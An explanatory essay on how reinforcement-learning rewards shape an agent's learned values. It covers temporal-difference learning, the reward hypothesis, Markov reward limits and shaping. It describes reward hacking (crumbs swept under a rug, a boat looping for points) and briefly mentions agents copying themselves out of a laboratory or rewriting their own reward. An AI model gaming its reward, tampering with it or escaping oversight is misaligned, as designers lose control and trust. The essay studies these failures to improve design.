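# Which reward should an artificial agent be given so that it learns sound values?

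## What is a reward, and how does an agent learn values from it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numbers that score what happens. The number it receives at each step is the reward. Someone other than the agent normally chooses the rule that produces the reward. The agent learns from experience which situations tend to lead to more reward, and these estimates guide its behaviour. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robots and, more recently, as a late stage in training language models. They know a great deal about how to make an agent earn reward, but much less about which reward to give a very capable agent so that its learned values match what its designers want.

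### Reward, return and value

The environment is everything the agent interacts with but cannot change at will. A chess program's environment is the board and the opponent, while a robot's can include its own arms. At each step the agent is in some situation, or state, written *s*. It takes an action, moves to a new state *s′*, and receives a reward *r*, a single number that may be negative. The rule or program that computes this number is the reward function. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

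An agent that cared only about the next reward would never do anything tedious for the sake of a later payoff. So the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full and the same reward ten steps ahead counts for about 0.39. For tasks with a definite end, designers can set γ to 1 and add the rewards up, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) do for a single drive in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Two agents that receive identical rewards can prefer different things if their discount factors differ, and Knox and colleagues treat a paper's omission of the discount factor as a warning sign.

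The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards, given its policy. The value function assigns a value to every state. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas uses coffee to distinguish reward from value. Drinking the coffee is rewarding, while grinding the beans is not rewarding but has high value because it leads to drinking the coffee. Value depends on what the agent will do next, so grinding would have little value for someone who always spills the cup. A good agent chooses by value rather than immediate reward, which is why, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), so many algorithms centre on estimating values accurately.

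### How value moves from the food to the sound

Nobody hands the agent these values. It could learn them by waiting until everything has played out and comparing its forecast with the result, but there is a quicker way, which Haas explains through weather forecasts. Suppose that on Monday the forecast for Saturday is a 90% chance of rain, and on Tuesday it is 60%. There is no need to wait for Saturday. Tuesday's forecast is probably the better informed, so Monday's was too high, and the forecaster can correct it at once. Temporal-difference learning applies this idea to reward:

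V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the agent's current estimate of the value of the state it has just left. The terms r + γV(s′) are a slightly better estimate because they include the reward the agent just received. The bracket is the difference between the two estimates, called the prediction error, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of it the agent adds to V(s) at each update.

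Suppose a sound is repeatedly followed by food. The only two states that matter are the sound and the moment after it when the food is due. The sound brings a reward of 0 and the food a reward of 1, and the trial then ends with no further reward. We set α to 0.5 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, γ to 1. Both states start with a value of 0.

On the first trial, the sound's value stays at 0 because no reward comes with it and the next state still has a value of 0. When the food arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and half of that raises the value of the food moment to 0.5. On the second trial, the sound still brings no reward, but the next state now has a value of 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the sound's value rises to 0.25. The value of the food moment rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. On the third trial, the error for the sound is 0 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and half of that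 raises its value to 0.5.

| Trial | Error at the sound | Value of the sound afterwards | Error at the food | Value of the food moment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

By the tenth trial the sound's value is about 0.99, although the sound itself has never brought any reward. Values can also fall. If the food doesn't come on the fourth trial, the error at the food moment is −0.875, that moment's value drops by half, and the sound loses value on the fifth trial.

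Something similar happens in animals. As *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* describes, cells that release dopamine respond strongly to an unexpected drop of juice, and with training the response transfers to the earliest cue that predicts the juice. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced the natural reward with a burst of light that directly stimulated dopamine fibres in the brains of mice. The light followed an odour on three trials out of four. In the five mice whose fibres responded to the light, a dopamine response to the odour gradually appeared, along with a dip when the expected light did not come. Both effects were small, about 5% of the response to unannounced water, but a prediction had formed from the dopamine signal alone, without food or drink. In further experiments the team estimated a discount factor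 of 0.53 per second, which would make a reward one second away count for about half as much as an immediate one, though another group's figure is nearer 0.9. Researchers still dispute how well the theory describes dopamine. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) mentions proposals that dopamine carries prediction errors about salience and movement as well as value.

### Three things that people call the goal

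*Principles of Robot Autonomy* follows common usage when it states that a reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". This is fine for setting up the mathematical problem, but as a description of a trained agent it conflates three things: the designers' aim, the reward they supply, and the agent's learned values. The aim is what the designers want the agent to bring about, whether or not they can write it down. The learned values are what the trained agent in fact pursues or avoids.

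The designers of a household robot might want a clean flat but have no instrument that measures cleanliness, so they award a point for every minute in which the robot's camera detects no dirt on the floor. The robot can then earn points by sweeping crumbs under the rug, which leaves the flat dirty. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) introduces it to students with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so turned his food and his daughter to gold too.

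The robot might still learn the value its designers intended. If they train it only in flats without rugs, it can earn points only by really cleaning, and it may come to value clean floors, even though the reward would also give points for hiding crumbs under a rug. This would be luck, and if the robot keeps learning, it may lose that value once it finds a rug and earns points for hiding crumbs there.

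Now suppose the designers replace the camera with an inspector who lifts the rugs and deducts points for any useful thing the robot throws away, and that this reward matches the aim in every case. But everything on the floor in the training flats happened to be rubbish, and the robot learned to value bare floors. In a family home, it throws out a child's toy bricks. The reward was right, but the learned values differ from both the reward and the aim. The family cannot tell from the robot's behaviour alone whether the designers should fix the reward or the training.

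*RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, gives these things separate symbols. An instruction I expresses the aim and R is a reward function. A learning procedure L takes R and an environment E and returns a policy, and a score S measures how well the policy's behaviour fits the instruction. The problem is to find

R* ∈ arg max S(L(E, R), I)

or, in words, the reward function whose trained agent behaves best according to the score. Nothing in the formula requires R to resemble I. The reward is a means of producing an agent, and its quality lies in the agent it produces. The formula also shows where the trouble sits for a very capable agent. It optimises behaviour in the environment E, and the robot that throws out toys did perfectly well in E. It also takes for granted that somebody can compute S. People can watch a robot mop a floor. They may have no way to score an agent whose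 work they cannot follow.

### What sound values require

Learned values are sound when they agree with the designers' aim, including in situations that never came up in training. An agent can predict its reward accurately without learning sound values. For example, a robot with the camera reward could predict exactly how many points the rug trick will bring. Its value function would be excellent by the standards of the field, even though the robot would leave the flat filthy.

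So the reward has to be right. By one precise definition, from Shi and Knox's *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), a reward function is human-aligned if it ranks whole courses of events in the order that people prefer. But a right reward is not enough, because the agent does not consult the reward function when it makes plans. Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera who works on the safety of brain-like AI, stresses in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that the kind of agent he has in mind cannot query the reward function about hypothetical situations. It can only build an estimate from the rewards it receives. It judges a new plan by that estimate, which the reward corrects after the plan has run. That is soon enough for most mistakes, but Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* gives examples where it would not be, such as a plan to copy the agent out of the laboratory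 or to rewrite the reward function itself.

The last example bears on the update rule's assumption that *r*, alone among the quantities in the bracket, comes from outside the agent's own estimates. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* places the computation of reward in the environment so that the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. A self-valuing agent breaks this assumption because it computes its own reward, judges its own success, or can alter how others judge it. Such an agent can reduce its prediction error either by correcting its estimate or by shifting the reward to match it, and only correcting the estimate requires learning about the world. Its designers therefore need a reward that stays right even when the agent helps produce it.

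### An open question

The reward function is usually a tiny part of an agent's code, but much depends on it. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a post from December 2025, Byrnes illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by reinforcement learning. If AlphaZero receives +1 for winning at Reversi and −1 for losing, training makes it increasingly good at winning. Swapping only the signs makes it learn to lose instead, until it is an expert at what Byrnes calls "Anti-Reversi".

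For a fixed policy, reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of every return, and therefore of every value. The agent learns the reversed values just as fast, and no step in the learning rule would detect that the rewards had the wrong sign. If the reward for the food in the example above had been −1, the value of the sound would have been −0.5 after three trials.

Byrnes offers this as an illustration, not an experiment. It is an easy case, because anyone who watched a single game would notice the error. Errors that leave behaviour looking right are more worrying. Byrnes hints at this difficulty by comparing a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. Only the first sounds sensible, but in practice they are the same reward function, because the penalty can only follow a detected lie.

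Byrnes writes that "no one knows" the right reward function for a general agent, one able to do the range of things a person can, such as founding and running a company. He adds that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. His estimate is rhetorical, but Knox and colleagues made a narrower count in 2021 and found that the standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, gives four paragraphs to designing a reward when no measure of performance is known beforehand. They also found no research on how to measure how well such a reward function serves the people it affects.

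Reward design has not been entirely neglected. In the discussion beneath *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a reader pointed to reward learning, which infers a reward function from human choices, ratings or demonstrations, and Byrnes replied that it belongs in the field he is calling for. Another reader argued that much the same question arises for language models, where one model may turn a written specification into the reward for another. There has since been progress on specified tasks. Shi and Knox start from a task in ordinary language, break it into measurable outcomes, choose some of those as reward terms, and fit the weights by asking a person to compare alternatives. But their method needs a task that someone can describe and a person who can tell which of two sequences of events is better, and designers cannot count on having either for an agent that may do almost anything.

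Byrnes allows that no suitable reward function may exist, and thinks that this too would be good to know. In the discussion of *Reward Function Design*, he also suggests that if designers could fully express the motivation they want as code, they might do better to put it directly into the part of the agent that makes plans, without using a reward.

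## Can the designers write down their aim and use it as the reward?

If the designers know exactly what they want, the natural plan is to write it down as a formula, use that as the reward function and leave the rest to training. This works only if some reward can express the aim and that reward produces a better agent than any other would. The first condition is closer to being true than the second.

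### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Researchers now call this the reward hypothesis. If it is true, there is a reward function for whatever the designers want.

The hypothesis is hard to test because people mean many things by a goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, made it precise by treating a goal as preferences between histories. A history is a step-by-step record of what the agent observed and did. Someone with a goal can compare two histories, and also gambles, such as a coin flip between a good history and a bad one. Gambles matter because an agent in an uncertain world can't choose exactly which history will occur.

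The team asked when a ranking by return can reproduce such preferences, if the reward depends only on the current step. Researchers call a reward of this kind Markov. The answer is that it can do so exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of them come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. "I can't compare them" is not allowed, even for things like justice and mercy.
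- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a 30% chance of the apple to a 30% chance of the banana, if the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom is new and concerns time. Take any two futures, A and B, and put the same step *t* in front of both. The preference between them may weaken, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step, but it must not reverse. If u is a utility, a number for how good each history is, the axiom amounts to

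u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

When γ(t) is 1, for instance, a person facing two equally likely futures does not care which of them the extra step delays. Given all five axioms, there is a reward function r such that, for every history h,

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the return from the previous section, with a discount factor that can vary from step to step. The reward is unique apart from its scale, and Bowling and colleagues give an efficient way to construct it from the preferences. They have also published a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

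The preferences may be the designers' own, and may concern things that the designers can observe and the agent cannot. They also don't refer to any particular environment, so a reward built from them ranks policies correctly in any environment. This helps designers who hope to write down their aim, provided the aim obeys the axioms, but some quite ordinary aims violate them.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

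In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer, Alice, who can convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, only through rewards. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of courses of events. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One case is small enough to prove in a few lines. A robot has to put a blue candlestick on a shelf and then a red one. Each can go at the left end or the right end. The owner wants one at each end and does not mind which goes where, so "left, right" and "right, left" are acceptable, while "left, left" and "right, right" are not. The robot handles both candlesticks whatever it does, and when it picks up the red one it has no record of where it put the blue one. A Markov reward can therefore attach a number to only four events: blue left, blue right,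 red left and red right. The returns are:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| left, right | yes | blue left + red right |
| right, left | yes | blue right + red left |
| left, left | no | blue left + red left |
| right, right | no | blue right + red right |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the sum of all four numbers, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. But if each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the first total would be larger, so no choice of numbers works. Discounting does not help, because it shrinks "red left" and "red right" by the same factor.

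The owner's preferences break the fifth axiom. The owner wants the red candlestick on the opposite side from the blue one, so switching the side chosen for the blue one in the earlier step reverses which side is better for the red one. Abel and colleagues give another everyday instruction that fails in the same way: choose any direction and keep going in it.

Such tasks are not especially rare. The team drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no Markov reward that could express them. The share of sets that a Markov reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

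They also found an efficient algorithm for telling which tasks are expressible. For a fixed policy, the return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights reflect how often the policy leads to each state and action. The algorithm calculates these weights for every acceptable policy and for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then searches for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and all their neighbours at least ε less, with ε as large as possible. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. If the largest ε is above zero, the algorithm outputs the rewards. If it is zero, as it is for the candlesticks, no suitable rewards exist.

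The algorithm is more useful for answering a question of principle than for building a robot, because Alice has to supply the set of acceptable policies. With three actions, there are 81 possible policies in a four-state environment and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ in one with a hundred states. She also has to know which environment Bob will work in, because Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that is right in all of them. This does not conflict with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, which starts from preferences between histories, because a list of acceptable policies need not come from such preferences.

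Another counterexample involves two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. They earn identical returns, so no reward can favour one over the other. Bowling and colleagues reply that the policies produce the same histories, so someone whose goal concerns histories should be indifferent between them. That is a reasonable definition of a goal, but designers may well care what a robot would do if a child ran into its path, even if no child ever does.

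### Several objectives, risk and memory

One number can capture an aim with several parts, though many people doubt it, once somebody has decided how much of one part is worth how much of another. Bowling and colleagues discuss a driverless taxi that should be safe, punctual and economical with energy. One number can combine these three, but it cannot represent a refusal to trade one for another. The taxi's designers might hold that no saving of time, however large, justifies any added risk of a crash. If so, no gamble between a fast, safe trip and a fast, slightly riskier one is exactly as good as a slow, safe trip, and this violates continuity, which requires such a gamble to exist.

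Limits on averages also cause trouble. Suppose a taxi firm wants to maximize its earnings while keeping its average energy use within a budget. A taxi that takes the fast route earns 10 and goes 1 over budget. On the slow route it earns 5 and meets the budget exactly. A parked taxi earns nothing and stays 1 under budget. If the taxi drives every day, the firm has to choose the slow route. Now suppose a coin flip decides each day whether the taxi drives or stays parked. The fast route then earns 5 on average and meets the budget exactly, while the slow route earns only 2.5, so the firm switches to the fast route. Adding the same chance of staying parked to both options has reversed the firm's preference, which independence rules out.

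Bowling and colleagues construct a similar example and conclude that constrained objectives do not always fit their definition of a goal. Under that definition the example doesn't contradict the theorem, but engineers and regulators routinely set limits of this kind, and it seems odd to deny that they are pursuing goals when they set them.

An aversion to risk can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. Its designers want a high total but dislike variance. If the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the number it did not receive, its total is always 1. The second policy is better if the designers subtract more than twice the variance from the mean. But that policy depends on the first number, which an agent that maximises the expected sum of a Markov reward never needs to consider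 when it chooses.

Here, and with the candlesticks, the remedy is memory. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are enough. The designers can reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far:

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the full history, apart from a constant. The candlestick robot would get 0 for placing the first candlestick and 1 for placing the second at the other end. Designers could just as well put the first candlestick's position into the robot's state, which makes the reward Markov again. In larger problems, using memory takes a lot of computation. If each step can go ten ways, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of only twenty steps. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that limited agents and observers may be unable to compute a reward that depends on everything that has happened. Memory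 also doesn't help the taxi firm, because its energy limit breaks one of the first four axioms.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's choices often violate these axioms too. Bowling and colleagues answer that having a goal is different from pursuing it rationally. This is fair, but designers who want to build a reward from preferences have to get those preferences from people.

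So a suitable reward exists for many aims, at least if the agent can remember enough. Specifying u is harder, because it must give a score to every possible history. The theorem assumes that the designers can already compare any two gambles over such histories, and most designers cannot.

### When another reward does better than the aim

Imagine that the designers do have a reliable score for how well an agent has done. It still does not follow that they should use it as the reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the measure by which designers judge an agent from the reward from which the agent learns. Take a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions and a range of environments. Let F be the measure, which scores a whole lifetime h. The optimal reward is

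r* = arg max E[F(h)]

where the maximum runs over the candidate rewards, and h is what happens when the agent learns from reward r in an environment drawn at random. The formula for automated reward design in the previous section has the same shape. Since F covers the whole lifetime, including the agent's early blunders, a reward can come out ahead because the agent learns faster from it. Singh and his co-authors had evolution in mind, with F as reproductive success, but F can just as well be the designers' own measure.

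Their first experiment used a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scored a point for every step it was not hungry. It became hungry again one step after eating, and it could not eat while thirsty. Drinking earned no points. The team tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned numbers to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let the agents learn for 75,000 steps.

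| Agent's condition | Designers' measure | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

For a hungry agent, the best reward is 0.04 lower when the agent is also thirsty, although the measure does not include thirst. Every reward function that did better than the best one ignoring thirst included a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because some reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agents ate too rarely.

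Agents that were rewarded only for not being hungry, and received 0 otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the agents explored too little. The agents began with value estimates near zero, so a negative reward would make an action they had just tried look worse than untried ones, and they would try something else. A reward that is never negative doesn't have this effect. But too little exploration cannot be the full explanation, because other reward functions that ignored thirst did include negative rewards, and the best of them still did worse than the best that took thirst into account.

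In the second experiment, the food was in boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat at once or the food escaped. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its score. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger slightly less when the agent was next to a half-open box. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and could feed themselves as soon as food appeared. Agents whose reward depended only on hunger had to start learning at that point.

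Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, had earlier let simulated evolution choose the evaluation function from which agents learn. Singh and colleagues describe evolution in that work as directly supplying secondary rewards, which are value estimates that agents normally have to learn. *Learning and evolution* explains why this could be useful. An animal's senses supply a huge amount of information, but only very indirect evidence of how well the animal is doing or what it should change. Evolution may be able to turn that information into a reinforcement signal that the animal generates for itself. Such an agent judges its own situation by a standard that evolution sets, because selection favours evaluation functions that help their owners survive and reproduce.

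An agent can do better on the designers' measure when its reward differs from that measure. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) traced this advantage to the agent's limitations. The researchers simulated a bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designers' measure was the number of worms eaten. The bird planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and the worm could be up to eight steps away. A bird that plans three steps ahead often finds no worm in any of its plans, so every action looks equally good and it wanders at random. The researchers therefore added a reward for actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current position, and tuned the balance between novelty and food separately for each planning depth.

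The extra reward made no difference at planning depth 0, because the bird acted at random, or at depth 8 and above, because the bird could always plan its way to the worm. At depths in between, it helped a great deal. In some cases a bird with the tuned reward did at least as well as a bird that planned two steps further but was rewarded only for worms.

The contrast was sharper when the bird could not see the worm until reaching it. With worms as its only reward, the bird ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random, which ate one every 167. With the best reward found, which gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and food only 0.147, it ate one every 13 steps. A bird that kept track of where the worm might be ate one every 9.

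In another of the five experiments, the grid contained a dark room in which the bird could not tell where it was. Penalizing the bird for going where its predictions kept failing, and giving it a small reward for trying new things, raised its intake from 0.014 to 0.090 worms per step, nearly the best possible. The same reward worked almost as well in a different grid, where a fan blew the bird off course. So a reward that compensates for an agent's weakness can sometimes work in new surroundings, at least if the agent has the same weakness there.

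Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from a separate reward, because it would already get the highest possible score on the designers' measure. This strengthens the case for using the designers' aim itself as the reward for very capable agents, if anyone can write that aim down. Rewards that help a weak agent may also become harmful as the agent improves. For example, a bird that can keep track of the worm doesn't need a reward that counts novelty nearly seven times as much as food, but with that reward it would keep chasing novelty.

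The optimal reward is also hard to find. The early experiments tried every candidate on a list, which is infeasible when the reward has many parts. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjusted the reward in small steps during the agent's lifetime.

### How people choose rewards in practice

Few practitioners run such a search. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They chose numbers, looked at what the agent learned, changed the numbers and tried again.

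To see what this can lead to, the team returned to the grid with food and water and trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, ten times each. They ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. The rankings were almost unrelated, though they would have been similar if some rewards were simply better than others. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 scored 0.07, and those for different learning rates scored 0.11. One reward function had an average score between 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8.

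The team also compared four learning algorithms using 107 reward functions and found agreement ranging from −0.08 to 0.25. These figures are less certain because the sample was smaller. For two of the algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the designers' own measure. This fits the conjecture that some learners don't need a different reward, but it also means nobody can tell which reward is best without knowing which agent will learn from it.

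In the same study, 30 people with some training in reinforcement learning attempted the task. More than half were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for those who produced the ten best agents. Every available algorithm could have learned from the measure itself, but 97% of participants added shaping rewards, which are extra rewards meant to guide learning. The best policy under the submitted reward solved the task for 83% of participants when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

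One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best state, and −1 for being both, the worst. Thirst seemed worse than hunger, so being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. Each number looks sensible on its own, but the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking forever. An agent can stand by the water and collect 0.3 over and over, while a trip to distant food risks a long, thirsty walk back at −1 a step. Most participants (83%) scored situations in this way, and only 30% said anything to suggest that they had considered how the rewards would add up. Booth and colleagues identify this as the main cause of the faulty rewards.

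Participants also gave up good rewards for worse ones. Of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. This was a single toy task, but an easy one, with four numbers to choose and a known measure of success.

Reward functions in published research on a harder problem have similar faults. Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, examined ten closely and applied eight checks to the reward functions. Failing any of the first five checks indicates a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

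| Check | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of driving, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged? | 13 of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, such as rewards for staying in the centre of the lane. None of the 8 examined closely discussed a guarantee. |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. |
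| Does it accept too much risk? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's. |
| Can the agent exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases, perhaps because the researchers had already removed them by trial and error. |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | All 10 did. |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | No overall count. |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so. |
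| Does the paper describe the whole problem, including the discount factor? | 1 of 10 did. |

The check on risk puts the continuity axiom to practical use. If a successful trip is better than staying parked, and staying parked is better than a crash, there must be some crash rate at which driving and parking are equally good. Suppose a reward function gives 100 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −900 for a crash. The penalty looks severe. But nine successful trips make up for one crash, so if a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, driving is worthwhile for any car that covers more than 95 km per crash. Knox and colleagues worked out this figure for the published rewards. Even the most cautious of them would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. (One of the nine rewards was for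 a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

One argument for such leniency is that, with a realistic penalty, a beginner that crashes constantly would learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or gradually raising the penalty to its true level. Either would let researchers decide how bad a crash is separately from how to help the agent learn.

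Shi and Knox's method, outlined in the previous section, is meant to replace trial and error. To find the objectives, the designers list everything they want from, say, a self-driving car, and ask why each item matters. Avoiding traffic saves time and avoiding tolls saves money, so time and money replace them on the list. They then choose a measurement for each objective and draw a diagram of which measurements affect which others. They can leave out a measurement if the reward already covers everything that directly affects it, and a standard algorithm finds the least demanding set of measurements that covers the rest.

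To set the weights, the person compares pairs of invented trips, and each answer rules out the weights that would rank the two trips the other way. The procedure chooses questions so that every answer removes a large share of the remaining possibilities. With only two terms, such as time and money, ten answers that each halve the range of possible weights would shrink it to about a thousandth of its original width. This is far more efficient than adjusting numbers and retraining. However, it assumes that a weighted sum can represent the person's preferences, and one careless answer can permanently rule out the correct weights.

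The measurements are another weak point. Shi and Knox recognise that an agent may exploit them. They recommend using several for each objective, so that the agent can satisfy them all only by doing roughly what the designers want. For collisions, their example is to measure peak acceleration or jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes. But a car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian does badly on both.

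## Should the reward say how good this moment is, or how good the future looks?

Designers who can't write their aim as a formula can ask a judge, a person or a model trained to imitate one, to score the agent's situation at every step. The score could measure how good the situation is in itself (its reward) or how much good is likely to come of it (its value). The difference matters because the agent adds up the scores it receives.

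### Paying for the same promise at every step

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from an entrance, through a hall, to a door, and hand it over. The handover earns a reward of 10 and ends the task. Nothing else earns a reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the robot goes straight to the door, the value of being at the door is 10, in the hall 9, and at the entrance 8.1.

A far-sighted judge might report these numbers. If the robot treats them as rewards, it can wait at the door and collect 10 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. Handing over the parcel brings 10 only once, so the robot never does it. Each 10 correctly forecasts the reward for a single handover, but the robot counts that reward again at every step.

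People who write rewards by hand make similar mistakes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) recalls two well-known cases. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a bicycle for moving closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal without reaching it. In a boat-racing game, an agent received points for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets over and over, and never finished the lap.

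### Why paying for changes in value is safe

The bicycle agent earned reward for approaching the goal and lost nothing for moving away. An obvious repair is to charge it for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly what the charge has to be. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. For each step from a state s to a state s′, add to the reward

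F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later state. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the path goes on forever and Φ is bounded, the term with γᵀ goes to 0. If the task ends, the designers set Φ to 0 at the end. Either way, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best.

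Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant, may make a worse policy score best unless the designers know more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that did not have this form. The self-driving papers in the previous section lacked this kind of guarantee.

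Since Φ can be any function, it can also be V*, the value function of the best policy. The judge then pays the robot for changes in value instead of for value:

| Step | Value paid as reward | True reward plus change in value |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance to hall | 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 |
| Hall to door | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Waiting at the door | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Door back to hall | 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 |
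| Handing over the parcel | 10, and the task ends | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

In the right-hand column, a perfect delivery earns 0 and every mistake brings an immediate penalty, so the robot can act well without looking ahead. Even if the judge's forecasts are poor, the terms still cancel and the best policy stays the same, although the robot may take longer to find it.

### How a small payment for the means can ruin the end

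The parcel judge gave each state a reward equal to its full value, which is an extreme error. Marklund and colleagues built an example with three states to show that a slight error can be just as harmful. The "common state" has a reward of 0. The "instrumental goal", which is only a means to an end, has a reward of −1. The "terminal goal", which people want for its own sake, has a large reward, M.

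In the common state, the agent can choose "stay" or "move". Choosing "move" takes it to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. At the instrumental goal, it can again choose "stay" or "move", and "move" always leads to the terminal goal. From there, the agent always returns to the common state. The agent could be applying for research grants, for example, where suitable calls are rare and writing an application is a chore, but a grant is worth the trouble.

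The designers want the highest average reward per step in the long run. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal. Each round therefore takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of −1 + 20 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest average any policy can achieve.

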